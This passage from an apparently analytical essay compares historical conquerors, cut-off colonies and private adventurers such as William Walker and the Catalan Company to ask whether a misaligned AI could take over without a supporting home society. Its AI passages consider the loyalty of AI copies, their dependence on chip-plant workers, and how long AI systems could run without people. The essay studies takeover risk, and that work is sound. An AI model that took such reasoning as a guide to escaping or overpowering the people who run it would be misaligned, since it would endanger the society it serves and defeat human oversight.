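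A home society could therefore also be a weakness for a conqueror. Charles could easily divide Gonzalo from his men because they still wanted to belong to Spain. An AI with no home society would lack that kind of support, but no outside authority could call off its followers in this way either. How much that matters depends on whether the AI's copies would stay loyal to one another.

### What a separate population added

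Gonzalo's men and Gasca's men were the same people. Over the following generations, it mattered greatly whether conquerors merely ruled a country or moved a population into it.

Historians call the second pattern settler colonialism. In *Settler Colonialism* (2010), Lorenzo Veracini dates Virginia's turning point to the arrival of wives at Jamestown. The English colony was founded in 1607 almost entirely by men, and until the wives came it could replace its dead only by shipping in more men. Afterwards it could in principle grow by itself.

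In *Ecological Imperialism* (1986), the historian Alfred Crosby attributed much of the European settlers' success to the crops, livestock, weeds, vermin and germs they brought with them, which he called their "portmanteau biota". Each helped the others thrive. Pigs and cattle ran wild and multiplied, European weeds covered the ground they had disturbed, and the settlers got meat and milk from land that had never supported cattle. Smallpox and measles killed enormous numbers of people who had never been exposed to them. On this account, a few thousand farmers could take over a region because their animals, plants and diseases were taking it over too. Crosby thought this worked best in temperate regions such as Argentina, Australia, New Zealand and much of North America, where most people now descend from Europeans.

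The advantage in disease was less secure than it sounds. People acquire immunity to smallpox by surviving it, and they don't pass it on to their grandchildren. Adults who had grown up in European cities had mostly had the disease, but children born in a small colony might not be exposed to it for years. When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, it killed more than 800 of the town's roughly 11,000 people. Europeans also didn't have the advantage everywhere. In tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed so many of them that large-scale settlement was impossible for centuries. People in India had lived with smallpox for as long as Europeans had, so it gave Albuquerque no advantage there.

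Smallpox helped Cortés, but livestock and farms did little for him, because his allies fed his men. A population with its own crops and animals mattered later, when the settlers had to live in the country without depending on the people they had defeated.

### Ruling people or replacing them

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, the Australian historian Patrick Wolfe (2006) describes settlers as trying to dissolve Indigenous societies while building a new society on the land. He distinguishes settler colonialism from genocide, although it has sometimes taken that form. Colonists who mainly want labour and tribute, by contrast, need the conquered population to survive and work. The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, for example, remained a small minority for a long time and lived largely on Indigenous labour.

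In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe explains why settlers elsewhere gave up on Indigenous labour, which they had usually tried first. It made little sense to depend on people they were trying to get rid of, and people forced to work in their own country could escape to relatives and allies nearby. Many others died of introduced diseases. Settlers called Indigenous workers lazy and unreliable, but Wolfe argues that the problem was location. Fijians, whom colonists in Fiji dismissed as hopeless workers, did well on Queensland sugar plantations after planters shipped them there. The founder of New Orleans proposed exchanging local captives for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean. He reasoned that the captives couldn't run away from an island and that Africans in Louisiana would be afraid of the surrounding Indigenous people.

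Settlers brought in other people to work for them, mostly under coercion, as slaves, convicts and indentured labourers. Although settlers did not need the people whose land they took, they needed workers from elsewhere and ships to bring them, so they were not fully self-sufficient. They also started with land where Indigenous people had already cleared fields, bred crops and burned forest into grassland. An AI that stopped depending on one group of people might likewise still depend on another.

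Historians disagree about how far Wolfe's distinction goes. The New Zealand historian Tony Ballantyne complains that "elimination" has become too broad to be useful, and the legal historian Lisa Ford objects to abstract analysis that ignores particular places. Veracini (2017), in *Decolonizing Settler Colonialism*, replies that Wolfe was describing a tendency and never claimed that settlers had succeeded in eliminating anyone. He also accepts that exploitation and elimination coexist and shape each other. That seems right for the Americas, where colonists in the same region could work some people to death while driving others off their land. The distinction is more useful for identifying what conquerors depended on than for classifying colonies as one type or the other. Conquerors who lived on tribute could lose everything if their subjects stopped working. Settlers had removed that danger.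 In The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe says the displaced people became a minority within a society they had not made.

### Who could change sides

Belonging to a separate population also let conquerors distinguish "us" from "them". A Spaniard in Mexico could usually hope for more from a bad Spanish captain than from an Aztec lord. Gonzalo Guerrero is famous partly because he was an exception. He was shipwrecked among the Maya some years before Cortés arrived, married and had children there, and, according to Díaz, refused to leave with Cortés in 1519. The other survivor, Jerónimo de Aguilar, rejoined the Spaniards at once and became one of Cortés's interpreters.

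Some Spaniards joined the Inca only when their own side was hunting them. After royal forces defeated Almagro's son in 1542, a handful of his followers took refuge with Manco Inca, who was still resisting in the mountains beyond Cuzco. They lived with him for about two years and then murdered him, apparently hoping to regain favour with the Spanish authorities, but Manco's people killed them before they could.

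Ancestry alone didn't explain this barrier to desertion. The Portuguese deserters in India had joined rich courts that paid European gunners well. After taking Goa, Albuquerque tried to create new Portuguese families by encouraging his soldiers to marry local women, who had to become Christians, and giving the couples money and property. Spanish conquerors also had children with Indigenous women. Francisco Pizarro's daughter Francisca was the granddaughter of an Inca emperor and died a wealthy woman in Spain.

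Wolfe makes the same point about settlers, who he says become settlers by taking land, not by birth. Governments decided who belonged on which side, and their rules varied from place to place. In the United States, the "one-drop rule" counted anyone with any known African ancestry as Black. Australian officials instead tried to absorb Aboriginal people with some European ancestry into the white population. Wolfe remarks that if Australia had applied the American rule to Aboriginal people, it could have become an Aboriginal nation overnight.

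None of the three Iberian commanders needed an independent lineage to win. They won within a few years, with men whom Spain and Portugal had already raised and trained. In Mexico and Peru, the Crown then ruled for almost three centuries over populations that remained mostly Indigenous or mixed, though it still relied on a steady flow of officials and immigrants from Spain. Where settlers became a majority, they could do without the home society. The British colonists in North America broke with their king in 1776, had French help in the war that followed, and then took Indigenous land faster than before.

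## Colonies and expeditions cut off from home

The British colonies that broke away in 1776 had about two and a half million people and plenty of foreign customers. Most groups that lost contact with a home society were far smaller, and few did so by choice. Their fates are the best available evidence of how long settlers or conquerors could last on what they had brought. This evidence is biased towards groups that lasted longer, because a party that died within a year on a remote coast may have left no trace.

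### Greenland, Roanoke and Jamestown

Icelanders settled south-west Greenland from about 985. At its peak the colony had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, who kept cattle and sheep, hunted seals and sold luxuries to Europe. According to CTV News' *Norse colonists in Greenland imported North American timber longer than suspected*, they exported ivory, walrus-skin ropes, narwhal tusks and live polar bears in exchange for necessities such as wood and iron.

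Greenland's own trees were unsuitable for ships or large buildings. Guðmundsdóttir (2023), in *Timber imports to Norse Greenland*, examined wood from five Norse sites under a microscope to identify its type and origin. About 36 per cent of it was from local species, according to Science Norway's *The Vikings in Greenland imported timber from North America*, and the rest was driftwood or imports. The colonists fetched some of the timber from North America themselves, but they needed timber and iron to build the ships for those voyages. In 1347 an Icelandic annalist recorded the arrival of a Greenland ship that had been to the North American coast, and wrote that it was smaller than the small Icelandic boats and had no anchor.

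The northern of the two districts in Norse Greenland emptied around 1350, and the last resident bishop died in about 1378. The last known visitors were Icelanders whose ship had drifted off course. They attended a wedding in the colony in 1408 and left in 1410. By about 1450 the Norse were gone, and historians do not know why. Science Norway mentions a harsher climate, famine and conflict with the Indigenous people. European buyers had also been turning to elephant ivory, so the colony's trade in walrus ivory may have failed before the colony did, and some farmers may have moved back to Iceland. The Inuit lived through the same climate with boats and harpoons that they could make from driftwood and the animals they hunted.

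The English colony on Roanoke Island, off what is now North Carolina, disappeared much faster. About 115 men, women and children landed there in July 1587. Their governor, John White, went home for supplies at the end of August. England kept its ships at home to fight the Spanish Armada, and White did not return until August 1590. He found the houses taken down and the name of a neighbouring people, the Croatoan, carved on a post, without the cross that the colonists had agreed to add if they left in distress. Bad weather stopped him from searching for the colonists. Some may have joined the Croatoan and had children there, but the English colony no longer existed.

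Jamestown had more help from England. Of the 104 colonists who founded it in 1607, 38 were alive when a supply ship arrived in January 1608, and they had survived largely on maize from the Powhatan, whose land they were on. In 1609 the flagship of that year's relief fleet ran onto a reef at Bermuda, and the colonists and the Powhatan went to war. The Powhatan besieged the fort, and about 60 of several hundred colonists survived the winter, some of whom had eaten the dead. In June 1610 the survivors abandoned the town, but as they sailed down the river they met a new governor arriving with men and provisions.

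The roughly 150 people on the wrecked flagship did much better. Bermuda had wild hogs, turtles and fish, and no inhabitants to fight. Nearly all the castaways were alive ten months later, when they reached Jamestown in two ships they had built from local cedar and parts of the wreck. Researchers have inferred from tree rings that the colonists on Roanoke and in Virginia also faced severe droughts, in 1587–89 and 1606–12. Their neighbours therefore probably had little maize to spare.

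### Greeks in Asia, mutineers and Polynesians

Alexander the Great left about 13,500 soldiers in Bactria, in and around today's northern Afghanistan, in 327 BC. Many of them hated living there. The ancient historian Diodorus wrote that after Alexander's death more than 20,000 Greek settlers from the eastern provinces set out for home because they missed Greek life, and that a Macedonian army slaughtered them. Alexander's successors sent more settlers. In about 250 BC the governor of Bactria made himself king, and the Parthians soon took the land between him and the Greek kingdoms further west.

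The next large Greek force to arrive came to reconquer Bactria. Antiochus III besieged the capital from about 208 BC, gave up after two years, and made peace. The Bactrian Greeks then expanded into India, where one of their kings, Menander, ruled much of the Punjab. Nomads took Bactria itself in the later second century BC, but the last Greek king in India held out until about AD 10. These Greeks ruled, taxed and married into a farming population that had previously paid taxes to the Persians. In India their coins carried inscriptions in Greek and in a local language. They still wanted some things from home. At Ai Khanoum, a Greek city in Bactria, archaeologists found a label for a jar of olive oil, which must have come a very long way.

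The mutineers of the British ship *Bounty* wanted to lose contact with home. In January 1790 nine of them landed on Pitcairn, an empty island in the South Pacific, with six Polynesian men, twelve women and a baby, and burned the ship. The mutineers treated the Polynesian men as servants and fought them over the women, and within four years all of the Polynesian men and five of the mutineers were dead. When an American ship arrived in 1808, one mutineer, John Adams, was living there with several of the women and some two dozen children. The women's knowledge probably helped the group more than the sailors' did, since the women knew how to make bark cloth and cook island crops. By 1856 there were nearly 200 islanders, and the British moved them to a larger island, though some families later went back.

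Polynesians had lived on Pitcairn before the *Bounty*'s people arrived. They traded with Mangareva, about 500 kilometres away, and archaeologists think the end of that trade helped end their settlement. A ship reached the *Bounty*'s people after only 18 years, so they never had to manage without iron for long.

Other Polynesian settlements grew large. Between about 1000 and 1300, people in sailing canoes reached Hawaii, Rapa Nui and New Zealand, bringing families, crops and animals. New Zealand was too cold for coconuts and breadfruit, but sweet potatoes grew there, and New Zealand's settlers learned to make clothing from a local flax. Geneticists estimate that they included between 70 and 200 women. Voyages to and from the tropics had stopped by about 1500. When James Cook arrived in 1769, New Zealand had perhaps 100,000 people.

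| Group | Size when cut off | Could it reproduce? | What it could not make locally | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norse Greenland | At most 2,000–3,000 | Yes | Ship timber, most iron | About 40 years after the last known visitors left | Unknown |
| Roanoke | About 115 | Yes, but with few women | Metal tools, gunpowder | Under three years | Colonists left the site; fate unknown |
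| Jamestown, winter 1609–10 | Several hundred | Hardly, with few women | Metal tools, gunpowder, and in practice food | About six months | Ships from England |
| Greeks in Bactria and India | Unknown, probably tens of thousands | Yes, partly by marrying local people | Olive oil, but few necessities | About 250 years | Conquest by nomads and neighbouring rulers |
| Pitcairn | 28 | Yes | Iron, firearms | 18 years | A ship found them; people still live there |
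| New Zealand | Unknown; began with a few hundred | Yes | Tropical foods | Some 250 years or more | European contact |

### A model of how isolated groups lose skills

A group with enough food and children might still lose skills over the generations. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how this could happen and applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas made it an island between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs and several kinds of net. The Tasmanians had also made fewer bone tools over time. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers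 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear about 500 years later.

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most pupils end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. The average skill then changes each generation by

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- z̄ is the average skill in the group, and Δz̄ is its change from one generation to the next.
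- N is the number of people who learn from one another.
- α is how far a typical pupil falls short of the teacher. It is larger for skills that are harder to copy.
- β is how widely pupils' results vary.
- ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577. It comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich assumes for pupils' results, called a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good ones.

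With that curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's average. Each generation starts with that advantage by copying the best person, but the pupils' average falls short of their teacher by α − εβ. This is less than the typical pupil's shortfall, α, because a few very good pupils raise the average. A larger group tends to produce a better best pupil, so it can maintain its skills despite larger losses in copying.

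Skill stays level when the gain equals the loss, at a critical group size of N* = exp(α/β − ε). If α/β is 7, then N* = exp(7 − 0.577), or about 616. A smaller group gets worse at the skill with each generation. Henrich took an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact, counted only adults of one sex, and got 800 to 1,000 learners, which would be just enough.

A slightly harder skill, with α/β at 8, needs about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, average performance of that skill would rise by 0.87β a generation. If the pool fell to 1,000, it would drop by 0.52β a generation, while the skill with α/β at 7 would still improve slowly. Henrich can therefore explain why Tasmanian stone tools became finer over the same period in which bone tools disappeared.

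### What Tasmania can support

The anthropologist Dwight Read rejected both the model and its application. Read (2006) argued in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they were doing, and that skills are more likely to disappear because people change how they get food than because there are too few experts to copy. Henrich (2006) replied in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* by comparing hunter-gatherer groups. He counted the parts in each group's most complex tools and predicted the total from climate. Tasmania's predicted total was 27.4, but its actual total was 7. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, had a total of 6 against a predicted 14.6. The people of Groote Eylandt had the same climate score as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, and their total was close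 to the predicted one.

Henrich and Read also disagreed about whether α could plausibly be so much larger than β. Henrich gave an invented example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom end up scoring between 20 and 40. That makes α 120 and β 20, a ratio of 6. If the best graduate always becomes the next teacher, then under the formula the average score rises by about 30 points a year with 1,000 novices a year, and falls by about 62 with 10. Read did not accept that real skills are like this, and invented scores can't show that they are. More than a decade later, Read and Andersson still argued in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model requires implausibly high levels of skill.

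Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed the Tasmanian evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they stopped, they were still making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also showed that the effect of group size on cultural complexity can disappear if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common.

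Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, had a good answer to the point about parents. The 2004 paper already included a version in which most people learn from their parents, which slows the change but does not alter the critical size as long as some people copy the best. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on this one case. Vaesen and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about Tasmania.

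Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested group size alongside at least one rival explanation, and six found no effect of group size. The two exceptions involved people who grow food. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) found an effect across ten fishing and farming societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, one of the critics, with Ruttle and other colleagues, found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkits better than population density does, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024).

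Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies used census figures, when the theory is about how many people share what they know. *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution* (Baldini, 2013) gives some support to that distinction. When Baldini split a model population into groups with small networks of teachers, total population usually mattered less than the size of the networks and the rate of copying errors. If that is right, a colony could lose most of the population that counts in the theory as soon as ships stopped coming, even if no colonists died.

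The loss would still be slow. Bone tools took thousands of years to disappear from Tasmania, while the Norse in Greenland had only decades. In a very small group, one death can do more damage than the gradual decline in the model. Adams could barely read until another mutineer, Edward Young, taught him. After Young died in 1800, Adams was the only literate adult on Pitcairn.

Copies of an AI model would be at the other extreme. Henrich notes that α and β are both zero when copying is perfect, so copies with the same weights would forget nothing, however few there were. They also wouldn't improve through lucky mistakes. Skills that exist only in people's heads, as some do in chip factories, could still be lost.

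### What the survivors had

Size did not decide which groups survived. Twenty-eight people on Pitcairn left a community that still exists, while several hundred at Jamestown starved in one winter. Families mattered over generations, but the Roanoke and Greenland colonies had families and still disappeared.

Food from a source that no enemy controlled mattered more. The castaways on Bermuda had such food at once, and the Polynesians carried much of theirs with them. The English at Jamestown had guns and iron tools but got much of their food from the people they were fighting. Groups also did better if they could replace their essential equipment from what was around them. The Norse couldn't replace ships easily, and without ships they couldn't sell ivory or fetch wood and iron.

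Pitcairn, Bermuda and New Zealand, however, had no inhabitants to resist the newcomers. They show that a small group can live without a home society, which is much easier than conquering somebody without one. Only the Greeks in Bactria and India stayed in power for long over a larger population after losing contact with home, so they are the closest match to a conqueror without a home society. They lived on their subjects' harvests and taxes rather than becoming self-sufficient, and they had taken over a country already accustomed to foreign kings. Their isolation was also never complete, as the olive oil shows.

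Being able to survive alone did not protect a society from people who had outside suppliers. The Moriori, descendants of Polynesians who had settled the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand by about 1500, lived there for some three centuries without outside help. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived on a European ship with guns they had obtained through trade. The Moriori chose to keep their long-standing law against killing. The Māori killed roughly 300 of them, out of fewer than 2,000, and enslaved the rest.

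## Adventurers who seized states without backing from home

The Greeks in Bactria inherited a country that Alexander's army had already conquered. Private adventurers who set out to take a country for themselves are the closest matches to a conqueror who starts with no sponsor. The best known is William Walker, an American who became president of Nicaragua in 1856.

Americans called such men filibusters, from a Dutch word for freebooter. Robert May's *Manifest Destiny, William Walker, and U.S. Filibustering to Central America* (2006) defines them as private military bodies that invade countries at peace with their own, without their government's explicit or implicit consent. A filibuster therefore lacks his home government's support, but he can still get recruits, money and ships from his home society, as Walker did on a large scale.

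### An invitation to Nicaragua

Walker had trained as a doctor, practised law and edited newspapers. In October 1853 he sailed from San Francisco with 45 men, occupied the capital of thinly populated Baja California in Mexico, and declared a republic. His men ran short of supplies in the desert, Mexican resistance grew, and by May 1854 he was back across the border.

In Nicaragua, by contrast, Walker was invited. The country had 25 chief executives between 1825 and 1854, and in 1854 its Liberals, based in León, revolted against the Conservatives of Granada. The Liberal leader agreed with an American businessman, Byron Cole, that Walker would bring 300 men to fight for the Liberals in return for land. The renegotiated agreement raised the grant to 52,000 acres and called the men "colonists" to get around an American law against private military expeditions.

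Walker landed in June 1855 with 56 men. The Liberals took them into their army as the American Phalanx and let them operate independently of the army's commander. Their first attack, on the town of Rivas, failed, but in September they beat a Conservative force on the shore of Lake Nicaragua. In October Walker commandeered a steamer, sailed up the lake and surprised Granada while the Conservative army was elsewhere. The Conservative general, whose soldiers' families were now under Walker's control, made peace. A Nicaraguan politician, Patricio Rivas, became president, and Walker ruled through him as commander of the army.

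### The steamship company

The steamer belonged to the Accessory Transit Company, which the New York shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt had founded to carry travellers between the east coast and California. Passengers went up the San Juan River from the Atlantic, crossed the lake by steamer and took a short road to the Pacific. At its height the company carried some 2,000 passengers a month, so Walker was fighting along a regular passenger route to both coasts of the United States.

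Charles Morgan and Cornelius Garrison, who were then running the company's business, agreed to bring Walker's reinforcements free of charge from New York, New Orleans and San Francisco. In return they wanted concessions from his government. Walker's recruiters promised $25 to $30 a month and 250 acres after six months' service, and advertised their office addresses in newspapers. They found many recruits among Irish labourers, failed gold miners and young men looking for adventure.

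In February 1856 Walker's government revoked the company's charter, on the pretext that the company had broken its terms, and gave its property to Morgan and Garrison. Vanderbilt, who had just regained control of the company, withdrew his ships, and for several weeks Walker got almost no reinforcements. Meanwhile Costa Rica, whose president expected to be Walker's next target, declared war. Its army routed an advance force of 240 of Walker's men in March and fought Walker at Rivas in April, but went home after cholera broke out in its ranks.

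Walker lost his Nicaraguan partners in June, when President Rivas and the minister of war broke with him and called for his overthrow. He held an election and took office as president in July. In September he legalised slavery. May argues that he did this to attract support from the American South, where many people hoped to extend slavery into new territory. Without the local faction that had brought him in, Walker depended more on his home society and made policy to please part of it.

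Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras joined Costa Rica and both Nicaraguan parties against Walker. Their fears seem justified, because he had told his envoy to Britain and the United States to promise nothing about Nicaragua's future conduct towards its neighbours. By the end of the year the allies had besieged his men in Granada, and his men had burned the city.

In November 1856 two of Vanderbilt's agents reached the Costa Rican capital with a plan to capture the river steamers. One of them, Sylvanus Spencer, guided a small Costa Rican force to the San Juan River in December and took the boats. By early January the Costa Ricans controlled the river and the lake. Several hundred recruits landed at the river's mouth under a Captain Lockridge, who had advertised for men in Texas, but they couldn't fight their way upriver. Morgan and Garrison soon stopped running their Pacific ships as well.

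Walker held out at Rivas until 1 May 1857, when he surrendered to an American naval officer who had offered to take him and his men home. He had controlled much of Nicaragua for about eighteen months. Charles Frederick Henningsen, who had commanded his artillery, later calculated that 2,518 men had served on Walker's side, of whom about 1,000 died in battle or of disease and 700 deserted. He estimated that they had faced 17,800 opponents. Henningsen had reasons to exaggerate the odds against Walker, but even if he did, Walker had lost more than half his men and could no longer replace them.

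Walker tried to return to Nicaragua in November 1857, and the US Navy arrested him on the coast within weeks. In 1860 he landed in Honduras. A British naval captain took him prisoner and handed him to the Hondurans, who shot him.

### A home state against its own adventurers

The United States had outlawed expeditions like Walker's before he was born. Congress passed a Neutrality Act in 1794, after a French envoy recruited Americans to fight Britain and Spain, and replaced it with a fuller one in 1818. Anyone who organised a military expedition from American soil against a country at peace with the United States could face three years in prison and a $3,000 fine. But Americans could lawfully emigrate, and a man who said he was a colonist was hard to convict before any fighting began.

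The law did not stop the expeditions. OpenStax's *The Filibuster and the Quest for New Slave States* mentions one in 1819, the year after Congress passed the second act. May's *Manifest Destiny's Underworld* finds that the government had little success in curbing them. Many voters liked the filibusters, and jurors were drawn from the same public. When Walker was tried for invading Mexico, a federal judge summed up the evidence against him, and the jury acquitted him in eight minutes. After his second attempt on Nicaragua, ten of twelve jurors in New Orleans voted to acquit, and the government dropped the case. May has never found a newspaper that refused a filibuster's advertisement because the advertisement promoted a crime.

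Presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore had reason to want the law enforced. According to The Historic New Orleans Collection, they worried that the expeditions, many of which sailed from New Orleans, undermined American diplomacy. Resentment in Central America outlasted the filibusters. Macmillan's *Beyond America's Borders* notes that no Central American state recognised the Confederacy in the American Civil War, and quotes a Guatemalan minister who blamed the expeditions that had set out from the South.

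The US navy was better than the courts at stopping these expeditions. In 1849 American warships blockaded an island off Mississippi where several hundred men were waiting to sail for Cuba, until the men gave up and went home. Their leader, Narciso López, was a Venezuelan who had been a general in the Spanish army. He later reached Cuba twice. In May 1850 he landed with about 600 men at Cárdenas, on the north coast, and took the town, but hardly any Cubans joined him and he left the same day. In August 1851 he returned with about 400 men, encouraged by reports of an uprising that the Spanish authorities had already crushed. Spanish troops hunted his men down within weeks. They shot 51 of them as pirates two days after capturing them, and executed López in Havana on 1 September.

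López had home support much like Walker's, including rich backers in New Orleans and plenty of volunteers. He had no local party to join when he landed, and he faced a colonial garrison that Spain could reinforce.

### A rajah, a mercenary army and a presidential guard

James Brooke, a former officer of the British East India Company, bought an armed schooner with money inherited from his father. In 1839 he sailed it to Sarawak, in north-west Borneo, where the sultan of Brunei's officials were fighting a rebellion. Brooke helped them end it. In return they made him governor in 1841, and the sultan confirmed the appointment the next year.

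Brooke's family ruled Sarawak as "white rajahs" for a century. They lived on local revenue, including taxes on opium and gambling. They governed with Malay chiefs and fought alongside Iban warriors from the interior. In 1857 Chinese gold miners attacked the capital, and Brooke escaped by swimming. His nephew arrived with Iban and Malay fighters, and they drove the miners out with the help of a trading company's steamer.

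Brooke did have British support, though. British warships joined his campaigns against coastal raiders from 1843, and in 1846 a British squadron attacked Brunei after the sultan had killed Brooke's main allies at court. Britain also gave him official posts. Sarawak became a British protectorate in 1888, which deterred rival colonial powers but didn't stop Japan from invading in 1941. The last rajah gave the country to Britain in 1946 because he couldn't afford to rebuild it.

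The Catalan Company had much less support. These mercenaries had fought for the Aragonese side in a war over Sicily, and peace in 1302 left them without work. The Byzantine emperor hired them against the Turks, but in 1305 his son had their leader murdered. The company stayed together, plundered Thrace for two years, and moved through Greece with its women and children, electing its own officers and taking in Turkish fighters. In 1310 Walter of Brienne, the French duke of Athens, hired it for six months and then tried to expel it without paying everything he owed. In March 1311 the company killed him and most of his knights in battle and took the duchy.

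The Catalans married the dead knights' widows, shared out their castles and lived on the work of Greek peasants. None of them ranked high enough to be duke, so they offered the command to one of their noble prisoners, who refused, and then to another, who accepted. In 1312 they asked King Frederick of Sicily for a ruler, and he gave them his young son as duke and sent a deputy to govern. The Catalans had no home society and were asking to join one, apparently more for standing than for soldiers, since few soldiers seem to have come. They ruled Athens for 77 years. By the end they were few and divided, and in 1379 another mercenary company, from Navarre, took the city of Thebes from them. Nerio Acciaioli, a Florentine lord who held Corinth, finished the conquest of Athens in 1388.

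Bob Denard, a French mercenary, took part in several coups in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa that became independent in 1975. In May 1978 he landed with about 50 men and overthrew the president. Ahmed Abdallah, an exiled former president who had helped pay for the coup, returned to office. Denard ran Abdallah's presidential guard, a few hundred Comorians under European officers. South Africa financed the guard because it wanted a base for evading sanctions, and France tolerated it. Denard's influence lasted eleven years, until Abdallah was shot in November 1989 during an incident involving the guard. South Africa and France then turned against Denard, French troops landed, and he left in December.

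He came back in September 1995 with 33 men in a boat and overthrew another president. France sent 600 soldiers, and he surrendered within a week. As with Walker, his home country's armed forces acted faster than its courts, and a French court did not convict him for his part in the coup until 2006.

### Lack of a home society, or too many enemies?

One explanation for the failures is that these men had no home society to support them. Another is that outside powers opposed them and would have defeated any force of that size. The table compares the cases with both explanations.

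| | Support from outside the country | Outside opponents | Time in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Thousands of recruits, until the route closed | Four neighbouring states and Vanderbilt | About 18 months |
| López | Two expeditions, with no later reinforcements | Spain; the US government tried to stop him | Less than a day, in one town |
| Brooke family | British warships, later British protection | None strong enough, until Japan | About 100 years |
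| Catalan Company | A duke and governors from Sicily, apparently few soldiers | The pope, Venice and the Brienne family | 77 years |
| Denard, 1978–89 | South African money, French tolerance | None, until both patrons changed sides | 11 years |
| Denard, 1995 | None that helped him once he had landed | France | One week |

The Catalans are the best evidence against the home-society explanation, because they had little help and still lasted longer than anyone else in the table except the Brookes. Walker's defeat is also hard to explain this way, because he had the largest flow of recruits.

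Opposition from outside is a better fit for how these ventures ended. Spain, France, Japan and the Central American alliance each ended an adventurer's rule or attempt to rule. But the Catalans survived outside enemies for decades. The pope excommunicated them, Venice forced them to give up their warships, and in 1331 the dead duke's son invaded with an army from France and Italy. The Catalans stayed in their fortresses until he ran out of money.

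The two explanations also overlap, because opponents often won by cutting off support. The Costa Ricans fought Walker directly in the spring of 1856 but failed to remove him. That winter they cut his supply line on the river, which took far fewer men and did more damage. Businessmen controlled that supply line, and Walker had made an enemy of one of them by taking sides in their quarrel.

A home government can also protect an adventurer by being willing to retaliate. When Spain shot López's men, crowds rioted on the Gulf Coast, but the United States did not go to war over people whom its own law treated as criminals. After Sarawak became a British protectorate in 1888, attacking it meant a quarrel with Britain. Adventurers like López had more enemies than they could handle partly because no government would retaliate on their behalf.

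Neither explanation deals much with local allies, who seem to have mattered at least as much. Everyone in the table who held a country for more than a week gained entry through people already there, either as a hired soldier or as a faction's partner. López, who expected allies and found none, lasted a few hours. Walker was strongest while he had the support of a Nicaraguan president and half the country's politicians, and the alliance against him formed after he lost that support. This is close to Kokotajlo's view that conquest is mostly a matter of getting people to obey you.

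Walker is therefore a poorer match for a misaligned AI than he first appears. His home society was not under attack, and it kept sending him men in defiance of its own government, much as Cuba had done for Cortés while he was defying its governor. A misaligned AI would be trying to overpower the society that ran its machines. The Catalans are a closer match, since they turned on their employer and then lived off his lands. But they were soldiers who could take food by force from any village, whereas an AI couldn't keep a chip plant running by force unless the workers cooperated.

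### The expeditions nobody remembers

These five cases are famous because something remarkable happened, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. Most attempts are obscure. McPherson (2001), in *Filibustering Expeditions*, writes that American filibusters launched dozens of raids into Mexico during the 1850s, some purely for plunder. Matthew Pinsker's timeline includes a Frenchman, Gaston Raousset, who declared the Mexican state of Sonora independent before Mexican troops expelled him. May describes a surprising number of plots that their organisers abandoned before anyone sailed. Of all the American expeditions of the 1850s, only Walker's took over a national government, so the success rate was probably a few per cent at best, and lower if the abandoned plots count.

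Nobody seems to have compiled the full list needed to calculate that rate properly. Government records are incomplete, and what they leave out depends on what officials wanted to report. *Filibustering*, a chapter on expeditions to Cuba, notes that President Grant announced in December 1869 that the authorities had broken up a number of them, but did not mention those that got through.

The nearest thing to a systematic count is in Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion*, but it covers a different kind of adventurer: agents of great powers who took territory abroad without their superiors' knowledge or authorisation, leaving those superiors to decide whether to keep it. Anderson identified 258 conquests and annexations by great powers between 1816 and 2014 and could classify 251. In 55 of those 251 (22 per cent), nobody in the capital had ordered or approved the acquisition beforehand. Examples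 include Andrew Jackson's invasion of Florida in 1818 and the Japanese army's conquest of Manchuria in 1932.

That 22 per cent is the share of successful expansions that began without permission. It doesn't show how often unauthorised attempts succeeded, because *Inadvertent Expansion* leaves out failures. Anderson explains that failed attempts are hard to find because capitals often ignored or quietly disowned them, and he acknowledges that this may bias the results. The book also excludes Walker's Nicaragua and Brooke's Sarawak, because no great power acquired them by force at the time.

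Anderson's cases still show how an unauthorised conquest could last. Jackson and the Japanese officers in Manchuria disobeyed their governments or acted without their approval, but they commanded national armies, and their governments kept the territory these men had taken. Anderson argues that governments were more likely to accept such a conquest when it carried little risk of conflict with other powers. Walker wanted similar backing from Washington. He got diplomatic recognition in May 1856, while Rivas was still president, but the United States never annexed Nicaragua or sent troops to defend Walker.

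## What AI systems need from people to keep running

After the Costa Ricans captured the river steamers, Walker's army held out for about four months on its stores and what it could seize. A copy of an AI model, by contrast, stops as soon as its computer loses power. How long AI systems could last without people depends on how much of the equipment around them would keep working untended, and on what the systems were trying to do.

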